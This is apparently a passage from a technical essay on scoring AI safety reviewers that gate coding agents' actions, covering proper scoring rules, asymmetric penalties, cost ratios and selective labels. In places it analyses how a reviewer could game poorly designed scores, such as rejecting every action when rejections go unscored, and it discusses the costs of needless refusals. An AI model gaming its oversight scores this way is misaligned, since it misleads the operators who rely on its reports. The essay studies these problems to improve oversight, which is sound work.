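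if the action was unacceptable: the integral of c × w(c) from 0 to q

if the action was acceptable: the integral of (1 − c) × w(c) from q to 1.

The first integral covers the operators who wrongly approved and the second those who wrongly rejected.

Honesty is optimal because a false report can mislead some of these operators and can't improve any operator's decision. Suppose a reviewer believes 0.8 and reports 0.7. Operators with thresholds below 0.7 approve either way, and those with thresholds above 0.8 reject either way. The operators in between reject when they should have approved. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (Reid and Williamson, 2009) gives the expected loss for each misled operator as the distance between the belief and the operator's threshold. If every threshold has a weight of 2, these losses add up to 0.01, or 0.1². This equals the expected penalty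 the Brier score adds for a misreport of 0.1, so the Brier score is the rule that weights all thresholds equally.

Shuford, Albert and Massengill (1966), in *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures*, wanted to score school tests so that students could maximize their expected score only by stating their real degrees of belief. For questions with two possible answers, they gave a method for generating a "virtually inexhaustible number of scoring systems, both symmetric and asymmetric". Leonard Savage developed the theory in 1971. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, gave its most general form, a method for comparing forecasters that includes all proper scoring rules and all simple two-decision problems as special cases. Any set of nonnegative weights on those simple problems gives a proper rule, provided the losses stay finite away from 0 and 1,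 and essentially every proper rule comes from some set of weights.

The rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however narrow, has some weight. An operator that is certain its own threshold lies between 0.6 and 0.9 might want to put weight only there. Flores and colleagues prove that such a rule is proper but not strictly proper. The rule puts no weight on thresholds above 0.9, so a reviewer whose confidence is 0.999 loses nothing by reporting 0.91.

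The representation also explains why multipliers fail. When a reviewer raises its report slightly from q, it changes the decision of the operators whose threshold is q. Per unit of increase, the reviewer's loss grows by q × w(q) if the action is unacceptable and shrinks by (1 − q) × w(q) if it is acceptable. The ratio of these two slopes is q to 1 − q, whatever the weights are. The operator may multiply both slopes by any positive number, and that number may differ between reports, but multiplying only one slope, as tripling the penalty for unacceptable actions does, breaks the ratio.

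Changing the exponent doesn't help either. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005) find in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* that, among rules that raise the error to some power r, only the square is proper. Once an operator has chosen how the penalty for unacceptable actions rises with the report, the slope condition fixes the penalty for acceptable ones, up to a constant.

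### A rule that charges double for a certain false approval

To make false approvals more expensive, put more weight on high thresholds, since those belong to operators who lose a lot from a false approval. A simple choice is w(c) = 6c. The weight rises in a straight line from 0 to 6, and the two integrals give

loss if unacceptable: 2q³

loss if acceptable: 1 − 3q² + 2q³.

A reviewer that reports 1 for an unacceptable action loses 2. A reviewer that reports 0 for an acceptable action loses 1. A reviewer that reports 1 for an acceptable action or 0 for an unacceptable one loses nothing.

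With a belief of p, the expected loss is

(1 − p) × 2q³ + p × (1 − 3q² + 2q³) = 2q³ − 3pq² + p,

and its derivative with respect to q is 6q² − 6pq, or 6q(q − p). For any q between 0 and p the derivative is negative, so raising the report lowers the expected loss. Above p it is positive. The lowest point is at q = p, and the reviewer that believed 0.9 and said 0.75 under the tripled Brier rule now does best by saying 0.9.

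Subtracting the honest loss from the expected loss shows what a misreport costs:

(q − p)² × (2q + p).

Under the Brier rule, reporting q with a belief of p adds only (q − p)² to the expected loss. The rule here penalizes an error of the same size more when the probabilities are higher. A reviewer that believes 0.7 loses an extra 0.023 by reporting 0.8 and an extra 0.019 by reporting 0.6. One that believes 0.2 loses an extra 0.008 by reporting 0.3.

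The 2:1 ratio holds only for certain errors, as the losses at other confidence levels show.

| Stated confidence | Loss for a false approval | Loss for a false rejection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.46 | 0.97 | 1.5 |
| 100% | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Below 75% confidence, a false approval receives a smaller penalty than a false rejection. This comes from counting "approve, 60%" as an approval, and is not a defect. An operator that thinks false approvals are twice as bad as false rejections should reject an action with a 0.6 chance of being acceptable. If it ignores the reviewer's verdict and approves only when q exceeds 2/3, the penalty is at least 0.59 for a false approval and can be as low as 0.26 for a false rejection.

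The comparison also depends on the baseline from which the operator measures the penalties. Buja and colleagues point out that adding a constant to all the losses for one outcome leaves a proper rule proper and equivalent to the old one. Suppose an operator keeps the Brier score but adds 10 penalty points whenever an action turns out unacceptable. A false approval made with full confidence then receives a penalty of 11 points, and an equally confident false rejection receives 1. The larger penalty gives the reviewer no reason to act differently, because it receives the extra 10 points even if it rejects the unacceptable action with full confidence. The penalties that matter are those measured from the score of a perfect report on the same action, for the same reason that Elkan's bank had to measure its errors from the right decision.

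### The penalty ratio and the average threshold

How should an operator choose the weights if it wants some other ratio? For rules with a limit on the penalty, a short derivation from the two integrals gives the answer. The largest loss on an unacceptable action comes from reporting 1, and equals the integral of c × w(c) over the whole range. The largest loss on an acceptable action comes from reporting 0, and equals the integral of (1 − c) × w(c). Let W be the total weight and m the average threshold, counting each threshold by its weight. The two largest losses are then mW and (1 − m)W, so

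largest penalty for a false approval ÷ largest penalty for a false rejection = m/(1 − m).

A ratio of 2:1 requires an average threshold of 2/3, and 3:1 requires 3/4. These values follow from the approval-threshold formula, applied to an average threshold instead of a single operator's. The Brier score has equal penalties and an average threshold of 1/2. In the doubled marking table, the worst mark is 15 below the best for unacceptable actions and 9 below for acceptable ones. This ratio of 5/3 requires an average threshold of 0.625, which is the weighted average of the table's five cut-offs.

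Buja and colleagues provide a convenient set of weights, the *beta family*:

w(c) = c^(α−1) × (1 − c)^(β−1).

The two parameters α and β control how much weight goes to high and low thresholds. Setting both to 1 gives the Brier score (up to a factor of two), and setting both to 0 gives the logarithmic score. As both grow without limit while staying equal, the weight concentrates at 0.5 and the rule approaches plain accuracy. Setting α = 2 and β = 1 and multiplying the result by six gives the cubic rule.

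For positive α and β, the average threshold is α/(α + β), so the ratio of the largest penalties is α/β. Buja and colleagues say that α/β acts as a cost ratio in the limit as the weight narrows to a single threshold, but the ratio of the largest penalties is exactly α/β at every width.

Keeping β at 1 gives a formula for any ratio k:

loss if unacceptable: k × q^(k+1)

loss if acceptable: 1 − (k + 1) × q^k + k × q^(k+1).

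With k = 1 this is the Brier score, and with k = 2 it is the cubic rule. If k is very large, the rule gives the reviewer almost no reason to distinguish a 90% chance from a 50% chance. At k = 99, the penalty for a false approval is about 36 at 99% confidence but only 0.003 at 90%. An operator who considers a false approval 99 times as bad as a false rejection would reject an action at 90% and be right at the threshold at 99%. The weak incentive therefore hardly affects that operator's decisions, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use the reports for another purpose.

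The parameters of the beta family are easy to set the wrong way round. Raghu, Pandey and Pandey (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, use this family to score the probability of success that a language-model agent reports at each step of a task. They recommend making α smaller than β to emphasize overconfident predictions of success, and their asymmetric example uses α = 2 and β = 4. But their own formulas for the largest penalties give 1/60 for reporting a probability of 1 before a failure and 1/30 for reporting 0 before a success, so the error they treat as more serious gets half the penalty.

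Raghu and colleagues argue that a small α shifts weight toward low thresholds, which a failed task's forecast is more likely to have wrongly exceeded. That's true, but an operator with a low threshold loses little from a false approval, so these thresholds add little to the penalty. Their example also puts hardly any weight on high thresholds. When a task fails, raising the report from 0.9 to 1 adds only about 0.1% of the largest penalty, compared with 19% under the Brier score and 27% under the cubic rule. They note that agents' verbal confidence often clusters near 0.95 or 1.00, which is where their asymmetric rule is least sensitive. An operator worried about confident false approvals needs α larger than β.

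The ratio still leaves the width of the weighting open. Setting α = 20 and β = 10 gives the same 2:1 penalties as the cubic rule, but concentrates the weight near 2/3, with a standard deviation of 0.08 instead of 0.24. Buja and colleagues favor concentrating the weight around the threshold that matters, and spreading it over a range if the costs aren't known precisely. For a reviewer I think the broader weighting is usually the better choice, because different actions have different costs and one report may have to serve several thresholds. (Winkler's method, which Iacopini, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020) restate in *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting*, instead rescales a symmetric rule around a chosen probability.)

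Rules without a limit on the penalty have no such ratio, but they can also be asymmetric. With α = 1 and β = 0, the loss is 1 − q for an acceptable action and −ln(1 − q) − q for an unacceptable one. The loss for a false rejection never exceeds 1, while the loss for a false approval grows without limit as the report approaches certainty. Apart from a constant, this is Karlsson and Lunander's continuous examination rule. They apply it to the examinee's confidence in the chosen answer, so it treats all answers alike. The rule treats approvals and rejections very differently when it is applied to the implied probability instead.

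### Charging for the verdict separately

Like the Brier score, these rules score only the implied probability, not whether the verdict is right. The average threshold doesn't determine the verdict, since it is 0.625 in the doubled marking table but the reviewer approves at any probability above 0.5.

If an operator wants the reviewer to give the verdict, it can add fixed penalties to a proper score, such as 2 points for a false approval and 1 for a false rejection. These penalties depend on the verdict and the truth but not on the stated confidence. If the form allows any confidence from 0 to 100%, the reviewer can express its belief with either verdict, so it can minimize the expected score and the expected penalty separately. It minimizes the score by setting q equal to its belief, and the penalty by approving when it believes the probability that the action is acceptable is above 2/3.

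Suppose the penalty is 2 for a wrong approval and 1 for a wrong rejection. If a reviewer gives an action a 0.6 chance of being acceptable, its expected penalty is 0.8 for approving and 0.6 for rejecting. Its best report is "reject, 40%", which combines the verdict with the lower expected penalty and an honest estimate of the chance that this verdict is correct. With only two verdicts, the reward that Damani and colleagues use is the special case in which the two penalties are equal.

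With the Brier score as the proper part, the total penalty is 3 for a completely confident false approval and 2 for a completely confident false rejection. The ratio is only 1.5 because the Brier score penalizes both errors equally. With the cubic rule instead, the totals are 4 and 2, a ratio of 2.

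## When should a confident false approval cost more than a confident false rejection?

A confident false approval should be penalized more than a confident false rejection when it does more harm and no later step accounts for that harm. If an operator compares the reviewer's probability with an approval threshold, the threshold already reflects how much worse a false approval is, and accounting for this again in the score can make the gate far too strict. An asymmetric scoring rule may still be useful there if it is proper, because it can give the reviewer more incentive to be precise about probabilities near the threshold.

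### Putting the harm in the score

Two reviewers that each judge 100 actions with complete confidence and get one wrong both have a Brier score of 0.01. The scores are the same even if one reviewer's mistake lets an agent delete a customer's database and the other's blocks the installation of a harmless software package. The Brier score therefore can't help a developer choose between them.

The best reason to put unequal harm in the score is that developers select and train reviewers on that score, so a harm it omits has no influence on which reviewer they end up with. The case is stronger when the harm is irreversible. After a false rejection, the agent can usually ask again or the user can run the command by hand, but if a false approval leaks a password, nobody can make it secret again.

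Someone has to count the harm, but that count doesn't necessarily belong in the score for confidence. The developer could give the deletion a weight of 10 and the blocked package a weight of 1, which gives average harm of 0.10 and 0.01 per action, and report the Brier score separately. Problems start when the extra penalty changes the probability the agent reports and an operator bases a decision on that probability.

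### Counting the same cost twice

Suppose a false approval is three times as harmful as a false rejection, so the approval threshold is 0.75. The operator sets up a gate that approves any action whose reported probability of being acceptable is at least 0.75. The operator also trains the reviewer on a Brier rule that triples the penalty for unacceptable actions. A reviewer that adapts fully to this rule reports p/(3 − 2p) when it believes the probability is p.

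| Belief | Report | Cost of approving | Cost of rejecting | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | rejects |
| 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.80 | rejects |
| 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.85 | rejects |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.90 | approves |

The gate now approves an action only if the estimated chance that the action is acceptable is at least 0.9. At 0.85, it rejects the action even though the expected loss from rejecting is nearly twice that from approving.

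Tripling the penalty divides the agent's reported odds by three. The threshold then requires reported odds of 3 to 1, so the agent's actual belief must have odds of 9 to 1. In general, a cost ratio of k applied to both the penalty and the threshold acts like a ratio of k². An operator who meant 10:1 would get 100:1, and the gate would pass only beliefs above 0.99.

This objection fails when the score alone determines the verdict and no later threshold applies. If every report above 0.5 counts as an approval, as before, the tripled rule sets the cut-off for approval at a belief of 0.75, so the higher penalty for false approvals is counted only once. The same is true of fixed penalties for wrong verdicts and of the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues propose.

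The objection also doesn't apply to proper asymmetric rules. Under the cubic rule from the previous section, the best report for a belief of 0.9 is 0.9, so a threshold of 0.75 passes the right actions.

### Asking for the probability without the cost

The simplest way to avoid counting costs twice is to keep them out of the reviewer's reported probability. Who runs a program affects how much damage a bad patch does, but not the chance that the patch breaks the program. A hobby website and a bank can therefore use the same probability with different approval thresholds. When the costs change, the operator can adjust the threshold without retraining the reviewer.

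Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, build a gate that decides whether an agent should act on something it remembers. In their example, an agent remembers a customer's shipping address from sixty days ago. It can reasonably use the address for printed documents but should confirm it before sending something valuable, even though the probability that the address is out of date is the same in both cases. The gate estimates and calibrates that probability, applies a loss that depends on the action, and then proceeds, runs a check or declines. It also penalizes declining, to discourage unnecessary refusals.

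On a benchmark of simulated tool use, the gate approved every safe action it should have and no harmful ones. An agent that always proceeded had a harmful rate of 66.67%. The gate's checking cost was also 33.9% lower than that of a fixed policy with the same inputs. This comparison with the fixed policy doesn't test whether costs should stay out of the probability, because both kept them out.

*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this directly, using code review. The study took 360 problems from Python projects and chose two AI-written patches for each, one that had passed an automated test suite and one that had failed. Four language-model reviewers read the patches and gave both a failure probability and a verdict. The prompts came in matched pairs that differed only in two lines, which stated the penalties for each kind of error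 and the resulting threshold for accepting a patch. One version set equal penalties, and the other made the penalty for accepting a failing patch ten times the penalty for rejecting a passing one. At 10:1, a reviewer should accept a patch only if its chance of failing is below about 9.1%.

That change should have affected only the verdicts, but the probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of this was ordinary variation between repeated calls with the same prompt. After subtracting that variation, Kudum and colleagues found a movement of 3.8 to 6.8 points for three reviewers. For DeepSeek it was 2.0 points, which wasn't clearly different from zero.

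The next table shows the average loss per problem when accepting a failing patch adds a loss of 10 and rejecting a passing one adds a loss of 1. Rejecting both patches always gives a loss of 1.

| Reviewer | Its own verdicts | Code applied to probabilities from the 10:1 prompt | Code applied to probabilities from the equal-cost prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.55 | 2.40 | 1.13 |
| Grok-4.3 | 1.37 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
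| Mistral-medium-3.5 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 3.74 | 3.53 | 1.08 |

All four reviewers did worse than a rule that rejects everything. Their probabilities caused most of the excess loss, since applying the correct threshold in code barely helped until the code used the probabilities from the equal-cost prompt.

In a controlled set of matched prompts, DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-5.5 gave failure probabilities 7 to 10 points *lower* under the 10:1 costs, and Grok's average hardly moved. This is surprising because a reviewer that shades its reports out of caution should rate patches as riskier when bad approvals cost more. Letting the costs affect their probabilities made these reviewers more lenient, the opposite of the double-counting example. The printed threshold may have acted as an anchor. When a separate signal gave the patch a clean result, Mistral reported the exact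 threshold as its probability in 37 of 80 cases, and in none of the 80 matched cases without that number. But those reports came with rejections, so they can't explain the bad approvals. The experiment also changed the cost and the threshold together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

Kudum and colleagues also tested a fully separated system. The reviewer saw no costs, a second model supplied its own risk score, and code combined the two and applied the threshold. With equal costs, this system accepted 58% to 68% of the patches and had a lower loss than the calibrated reviewer alone. At 10:1, it accepted none. Separation removed the excess loss, but the reviewers still couldn't tell good patches from bad ones well enough to approve any at that ratio.

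### Paying for precision where decisions turn

Keeping the consequences of errors out of the reported probability makes the report honest, but it can still be inaccurate. A proper asymmetric rule can help because reviewers have limited capacity and time, and the rule affects which actions they learn to judge accurately. If a reviewer could judge every action accurately without effort, every strictly proper rule would lead it to the same reports, and the choice between them wouldn't matter.

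Suppose a small model can learn to judge only one of two groups of requests correctly. In the first group, 60% of the actions are acceptable, but the model will estimate 70% if it doesn't learn that group. In the second, 30% are acceptable, but the model will estimate 40% if it doesn't learn that one. Under the Brier score, both mistakes add 0.01 to the expected loss, so the score gives no preference for learning either group. But an operator who considers a false approval twice as bad as a false rejection approves an action only when its estimated probability of being acceptable is above 2/3. The first mistake leads that operator to approve actions that should be rejected, while the second doesn't change any decisions. The cubic rule adds 0.020 for the first mistake and 0.011 for the second, so it favors learning the first group.

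Effort works similarly. If Codex's reviewer could run a check that would prove whether an action is acceptable, how much effort would that check be worth?

| Belief before the check | Gain under the Brier score | Gain under the cubic rule | Saving for a 2:1 operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.099 | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.171 | 0.2 |

The operator benefits twice as much from checking the action that would otherwise be approved, because a mistake there does twice as much harm. The Brier score rewards the reviewer equally for both checks, and multiplying the score by a constant keeps those rewards equal. The cubic rule's rewards are close to what each check is worth to the operator. If the effort of a check is equivalent to losing 0.12 points, the reviewer will run the check at 0.9 and skip it at 0.1, which is roughly what the operator would want.

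Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about medicine in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*. A clinic with one fixed threshold only needs the model to put patients on the correct side of it. If the threshold may vary, the model has to be well calibrated across the range of plausible thresholds, but errors far outside that range don't harm the clinic's decisions. For an agent's reviewer, the range will often be wide, because the same reviewer may judge everything from a file rename to a bank transfer.

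For catastrophic actions, the decision may turn on whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a million. The Brier score is almost useless there. Reporting one in a million when the truth is one in a thousand adds only about 0.000001 to the expected loss. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) gives a proper rule for this kind of problem, with earthquakes as the example. A forecaster who reports a probability q of an earthquake receives

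1 − q if no earthquake happens

1 − q + ln q if one does.

If the true probability is p, the expected reward is 1 − q + p ln q. Its slope, −1 + p/q, is zero at q = p, so the agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p. Under this rule, the penalty for the same mistake is about 0.006, roughly 6,000 times the penalty under the Brier score. If q is the probability that an action is unacceptable, this is the rule that the previous section derived from Karlsson and Lunander's examination marks.

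### When nearly every request is acceptable

Base rates are a separate reason for asymmetry, unrelated to harm. The reviewer that always reports 0.99 has a Brier score of 0.0099 on the 1,000 invented requests. If only half of them were acceptable, an equally uninformative reviewer that always reported 0.5 would score 0.25. The difference between these scores comes entirely from the workloads.

The obvious fix is to report a skill score, here the percentage improvement over a constant baseline. Meteorologists often use this kind of score, but *Evaluating probability forecasts* (2012) notes that it isn't proper. The reviewer that flags 20 doubtful cases among the 1,000 invented requests has a Brier score of 0.005, about 49% better than the baseline.

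A single action shows why. The baseline's own Brier score is 0.0001 if the action is acceptable and 0.9801 if it's unacceptable. Dividing by that number therefore multiplies the two penalties by very different amounts. A reviewer with a belief of 0.5 would do best to report 0.9999. (The distortion fades over many actions, because the baseline's average score settles down.)

Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, developed a family of asymmetric rules that measure skill without this problem. For a baseline c and a report r, the quadratic version is

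(baseline's Brier score − reviewer's Brier score) / T,

where T is (1 − c)² if r is at or above c, and c² if it's below. The divisor depends on which side of the baseline the report falls, and not on the outcome. A perfect report scores 1 and a report equal to the baseline scores 0. According to *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021), Winkler showed that the result is strictly proper for any constant baseline strictly between 0 and 1, provided the underlying rule is strictly proper.

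With a belief of p, an honest report has an expected score of

((p − c)/(1 − c))² above the baseline

((c − p)/c)² below it.

The reviewer gains nothing by repeating the base rate and gains more the further it can justifiably move away from it.

At a baseline of 0.99, a false approval made with full confidence scores −199, and a false rejection made with full confidence scores about −1.02. These are 200 and about 2.02 points below the perfect score of 1, a ratio of 99:1. That ratio is the odds that a request is acceptable. It doesn't depend on how much harm each mistake does, and would be the same if every mistake cost the operator one dollar.

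An operator who mistakes the baseline in Winkler's score for a cost ratio can choose the wrong reviewer. Suppose ten of 1,000 requests are bad. One reviewer flags 20 doubtful requests, including all ten bad ones. Another identifies five of the bad requests with certainty and gives every other request the same 990/995 probability of being good. Both have Brier scores of about 0.0050, but Winkler's score is 0.98 for the first and 0.25 for the second. That ranking makes sense if a false approval is 99 times as bad as a false rejection, because the second reviewer's five false approvals would count as 495 and the first reviewer's ten false rejections as 10. If the two errors are equally bad, the second reviewer is better because it makes five mistakes instead of ten.

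Winkler tested the rule on US National Weather Service rain forecasts for 20 cities from 1966 to 1983. The cities' average rainfall frequency had a correlation of 0.87 with their Brier scores, 0.76 with their ordinary skill scores and 0.44 with their Winkler scores, so his rule removed much, but not all, of the influence of local climate. *Evaluating probability forecasts* later compared six cities and found the same pattern, but the margins of error were considerably wider where it rained on fewer than a tenth of days. The margins would also be wider where bad actions are rare, because one certain approval of an unacceptable action among the 1,000 requests lowers the average Winkler score by about 0.2.

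*PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) uses Winkler's rule to score programs that predict whether a language model will answer a question correctly. A program that always states the model's average success rate gets 0 whether that rate is 50% or 90%, so results can be compared across models. For reviewers too, the rule's proper use is to compare skill across workloads, with the cost ratio chosen separately.

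Base rates also change what a reported probability means. If the mix of good and bad actions changes but the features of each kind stay the same, Bayes' rule multiplies the reported odds by the change in the base-rate odds. In the patch-review experiment, half the patches failed by design, and the separated system accepted none at 10:1. If 99% of patches were acceptable instead, a patch with a calibrated 10% chance of passing in the balanced test would have odds of 11 to 1 in its favor, enough to clear the threshold. The same reviewers, who approved no patches in the balanced test, would then approve nearly all of them at the same 10:1 ratio.

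Flores and colleagues deal with this in medicine, where a disease may be much rarer in the clinic than in the data used to build the model. They propose a modified logarithmic score that averages cost-weighted performance over a plausible range of disease rates. The evaluator chooses the range's lower and upper limits, which they consider more intuitive than setting the parameters of a beta distribution. A reviewer's operator could likewise state that 95% to 99.5% of requests will be acceptable and test performance over that range.

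### What a needless rejection costs

All these calculations need a penalty for false rejections, which is easy to set too low. A leaked password leads to an incident report, but nobody writes down the minutes lost to a blocked command, and the operator may never learn that the action was harmless because it never ran. Those minutes add up when good requests vastly outnumber bad ones. If a reviewer rejects 2% of the 990 good requests in the invented set, it blocks about 20 good actions to stop at most ten bad ones.

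Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows how strongly the chosen costs can determine the result. He collected 125 coding-agent actions, most of them deliberately hard to judge, and labelled them himself: 42 safe, 52 in need of approval and 31 that a guard should block. The guard could let an action run or send it to a person, at these costs:

| Turan's label | Let it run | Send it to a person |
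|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

The guard used fixed rules to score the clear cases and a language model to score the rest for risk from 0 to 100. With Claude Haiku, the cut-off with the lowest total penalty was 0, which sends every action to a person. With the stronger Claude Sonnet, it was 10, which let a few actions run. Sending every action to a person gives a total penalty of 73 points, while letting every action run gives 1,810, so the guard would have had to be very good to do better than sending everything to a person.

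Turan chose the ratio of 50 himself and notes that a less extreme one would move the best policy away from sending everything to a person. The Haiku guard also had poor resolution on these cases, since it could catch every dangerous action only by raising a false alarm on nearly every safe one.

The table sets the cost of an interruption at 1, however many the person has already had that day. Turan's second analysis drops that assumption. In his simulation, a person judges every request correctly up to some capacity, after which reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, sending every action to the person let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of actions let 42% through. This result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, so it isn't evidence about real reviewers, but it shows how more oversight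 could make a system less safe.

The simulation also suggests a way to set the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the person is already past capacity and ten dangerous requests are still to come. One more needless request makes each dangerous one two percentage points more likely to slip through, which adds 0.2 expected misses in total. At 50 points per miss, that raises the cost of the false alarm from its nominal 1 point to 11. The ratio of miss cost to false-alarm cost then falls from 50:1 to 50:11, and the approval threshold falls from 0.98 to 0.82.

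Workarounds can have a similar effect. A Codex user tired of rejections can switch to the mode with no limits, and then no reviewer sees the next dangerous command. Suppose a false approval costs 30, the delay from a false rejection costs 1, and one false rejection in 50 leads a user to turn off the review long enough for one bad action to get through. That adds 30/50, or 0.6, to the cost of each false rejection and lowers the threshold from 0.97 to 0.95. The one-in-50 rate is invented, but operators could measure the real rate by counting how often users disable the review soon after a rejection.

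### Who should set the ratio?

The acting agent shouldn't set the ratio of the penalty for a false approval to the penalty for a false rejection, since it gains from approval. The reviewer's developer usually can't set it, because the same command may be harmless on a test machine and disastrous on a hospital's server. The people who bear the consequences are better placed to set it, but the two errors often affect different people. A false rejection delays the user, while a false approval may expose the data of customers who never hear about the decision. If users alone set the ratio, they have reason to set it too low. The operator could reasonably set a minimum ratio for each type of action, based on the harm to others, and users could raise it if they want more protection for their own files.

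People will disagree about the number. Turan asked a language model to label his 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one focused on compliance. Agreement among the roles was 0.52, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The pragmatic role called 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Because the roles were all played by a model, the figure is weak evidence of how far human reviewers would agree.

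Labels can also cause the harm of a false approval to be counted twice. A cautious labeller may mark an action as unacceptable because it has a small chance of doing great harm, so the label already reflects a view of how bad false approvals are. If the operator then weights false approvals against false rejections at 50:1, caution affects both the label and the threshold. Labels should therefore record whether the action was acceptable given what it actually did, and leave risk tolerance to whoever sets the ratio.

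An operator who can't name a ratio can ask the easier question of how many needless rejections would be worth accepting to prevent one false approval of this type. An answer of 20 means a threshold of 20/21, or about 0.95. Seeing the consequences before choosing a number also helps. Kudum and colleagues recommend reporting how many actions a system accepts, and at what loss, over the whole range of plausible costs.

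## What changes when the outcome of a rejected action is never seen?

Scoring a verdict requires knowing whether the action was acceptable. People can usually tell once an approved action has run, but a rejected action never runs, so a wrong rejection often goes unnoticed. If the operator scores only the outcomes it sees, the reviewer can avoid every penalty by rejecting every action, even if the rule penalizes both kinds of error equally.

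When the outcomes of rejected actions are never seen, a reviewer can avoid all penalties by rejecting everything. Suppose 100 requests each have a 0.9 chance of being acceptable, and the penalty for a wrong verdict is 1 point. A reviewer that approves them all loses about 10 points, because the operator sees every mistake. A reviewer that rejects them all makes about 90 mistakes but gets a perfect score, because the operator sees none of them. The Brier score has the same flaw, since at a belief of 0.9 an honest approval has an expected penalty of 0.09 and an unscored rejection has none.

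The bias reverses if the rule gives rewards instead of penalties. Under the combined reward of Damani and colleagues, an honest approval earns p² on average, where p is the reviewer's belief that the action is acceptable. This is positive whenever p is above zero, so a reviewer whose rejections go unscored would approve everything, even an action it gives a 10% chance of being acceptable. Leaving rejections unscored amounts to giving each of them a 0, which is the best possible result under the Brier score but a poor one under the combined reward.

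### Labels that depend on the decision

Machine-learning researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) gives examples from lending and bail. A lender must make a loan to learn whether the applicant repays it, and a court must grant bail to learn whether the defendant returns without committing another offense.

According to *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues showed in 2017 that the cases with known outcomes aren't a random sample, so a model's measured performance on them can be biased. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) ran into this problem when they compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's predictions. If the algorithm would have released someone the judge jailed, there is no outcome to score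 its prediction against.

The same problem arises when a developer wants to replace one reviewer with another. In OpenAI's snapshot of 720 reviewed requests, the developer can find out what happened after the 713 approvals. A more lenient reviewer would differ from the current one on the 7 denials, and the log doesn't record what those actions would have done. After four of the denials the agent found a safer route, which suggests that those denials did little damage, but not that they were right. As D'Amour (2025) notes in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the evaluation data come from the decision system that people hope to improve.

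Lakkaraju and colleagues avoided part of the problem by comparing decision-makers who differ in leniency. For example, an operator might randomly assign 1,000 requests to each of two reviewers. The lenient one approves 950, of which 930 prove acceptable. The strict one approves 800, of which 790 prove acceptable. Switching from the lenient reviewer to the strict one therefore blocks about 140 good actions and stops about 10 bad ones, so it's worthwhile only if a false approval is more than 14 times as bad as a false rejection. This comparison doesn't require guessing the outcome of any rejected request, but it can't show how the 50 requests that even the lenient reviewer rejected would have turned out. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) extends the idea from evaluating a fixed model to training a new one.

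Using the outcome of a similar approved request to estimate what a rejected one would have done can be misleading. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that the decision-maker may have seen something that the records don't contain. If a reviewer ran a check, found a problem and rejected the command without logging the check, similar approved commands will make it seem safer than it was. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections for biased samples often fail even when nothing is missing from the records. This can happen when the reviewer always rejects a certain kind of action, such as deleting backups, so that there is no similar approved action to compare it with.

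### Learning only from approvals

A reviewer that learns from outcomes can keep wrongly believing that some kind of command is dangerous, because it rejects every example and never sees evidence to the contrary.

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied this kind of learning in 2000 under the name *apple tasting*. In the version that *Apple Tasting* (2023) defines, a learner receives one case at a time, predicts 0 or 1, and finds out the correct answer only when it predicts 1. All its mistakes count, including those that are never observed. The learner succeeds if its *regret*, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best rule in a given class, grows more slowly than the number of cases. A spam filter is a common example, because people notice junk that reaches the inbox but seldom check the blocked mail for good messages.

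One-sided feedback makes learning harder without making it impossible. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) proves that any class of rules that can be learned in the easiest standard setting, with full feedback, can also be learned from approvals alone, even by a learner that makes no random choices. (In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner can also choose which case to judge next.)

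A learner in this position sometimes has to approve an action for the sake of the information. Let a false approval cost 3 and a correct approval gain 1 compared with rejecting, so that the approval threshold is 0.75. The same command will come up 100 times. It is either always acceptable or never acceptable, and the reviewer thinks the chances are even. Judged alone, the first request falls well short of the threshold. But approving it once settles the matter, for an expected gain of

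0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 3 = 48.5,

while a reviewer that follows the threshold rejects all 100 and gains nothing. The calculation depends on the reviewer being able to afford the mistake. If a bad approval would wipe a hospital's records, at a cost of 1,000 instead of 3, the experiment has an expected loss of 450.

### Finding out about rejected actions

The safest way to score a rejection is to ask experts whether the action would have been acceptable. Medicine has to do this too, because a treatment decision can make it impossible to observe whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy* has experts estimate what would have happened to such patients. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and uses the experts' estimates, which it calls imperfect, only for the others.

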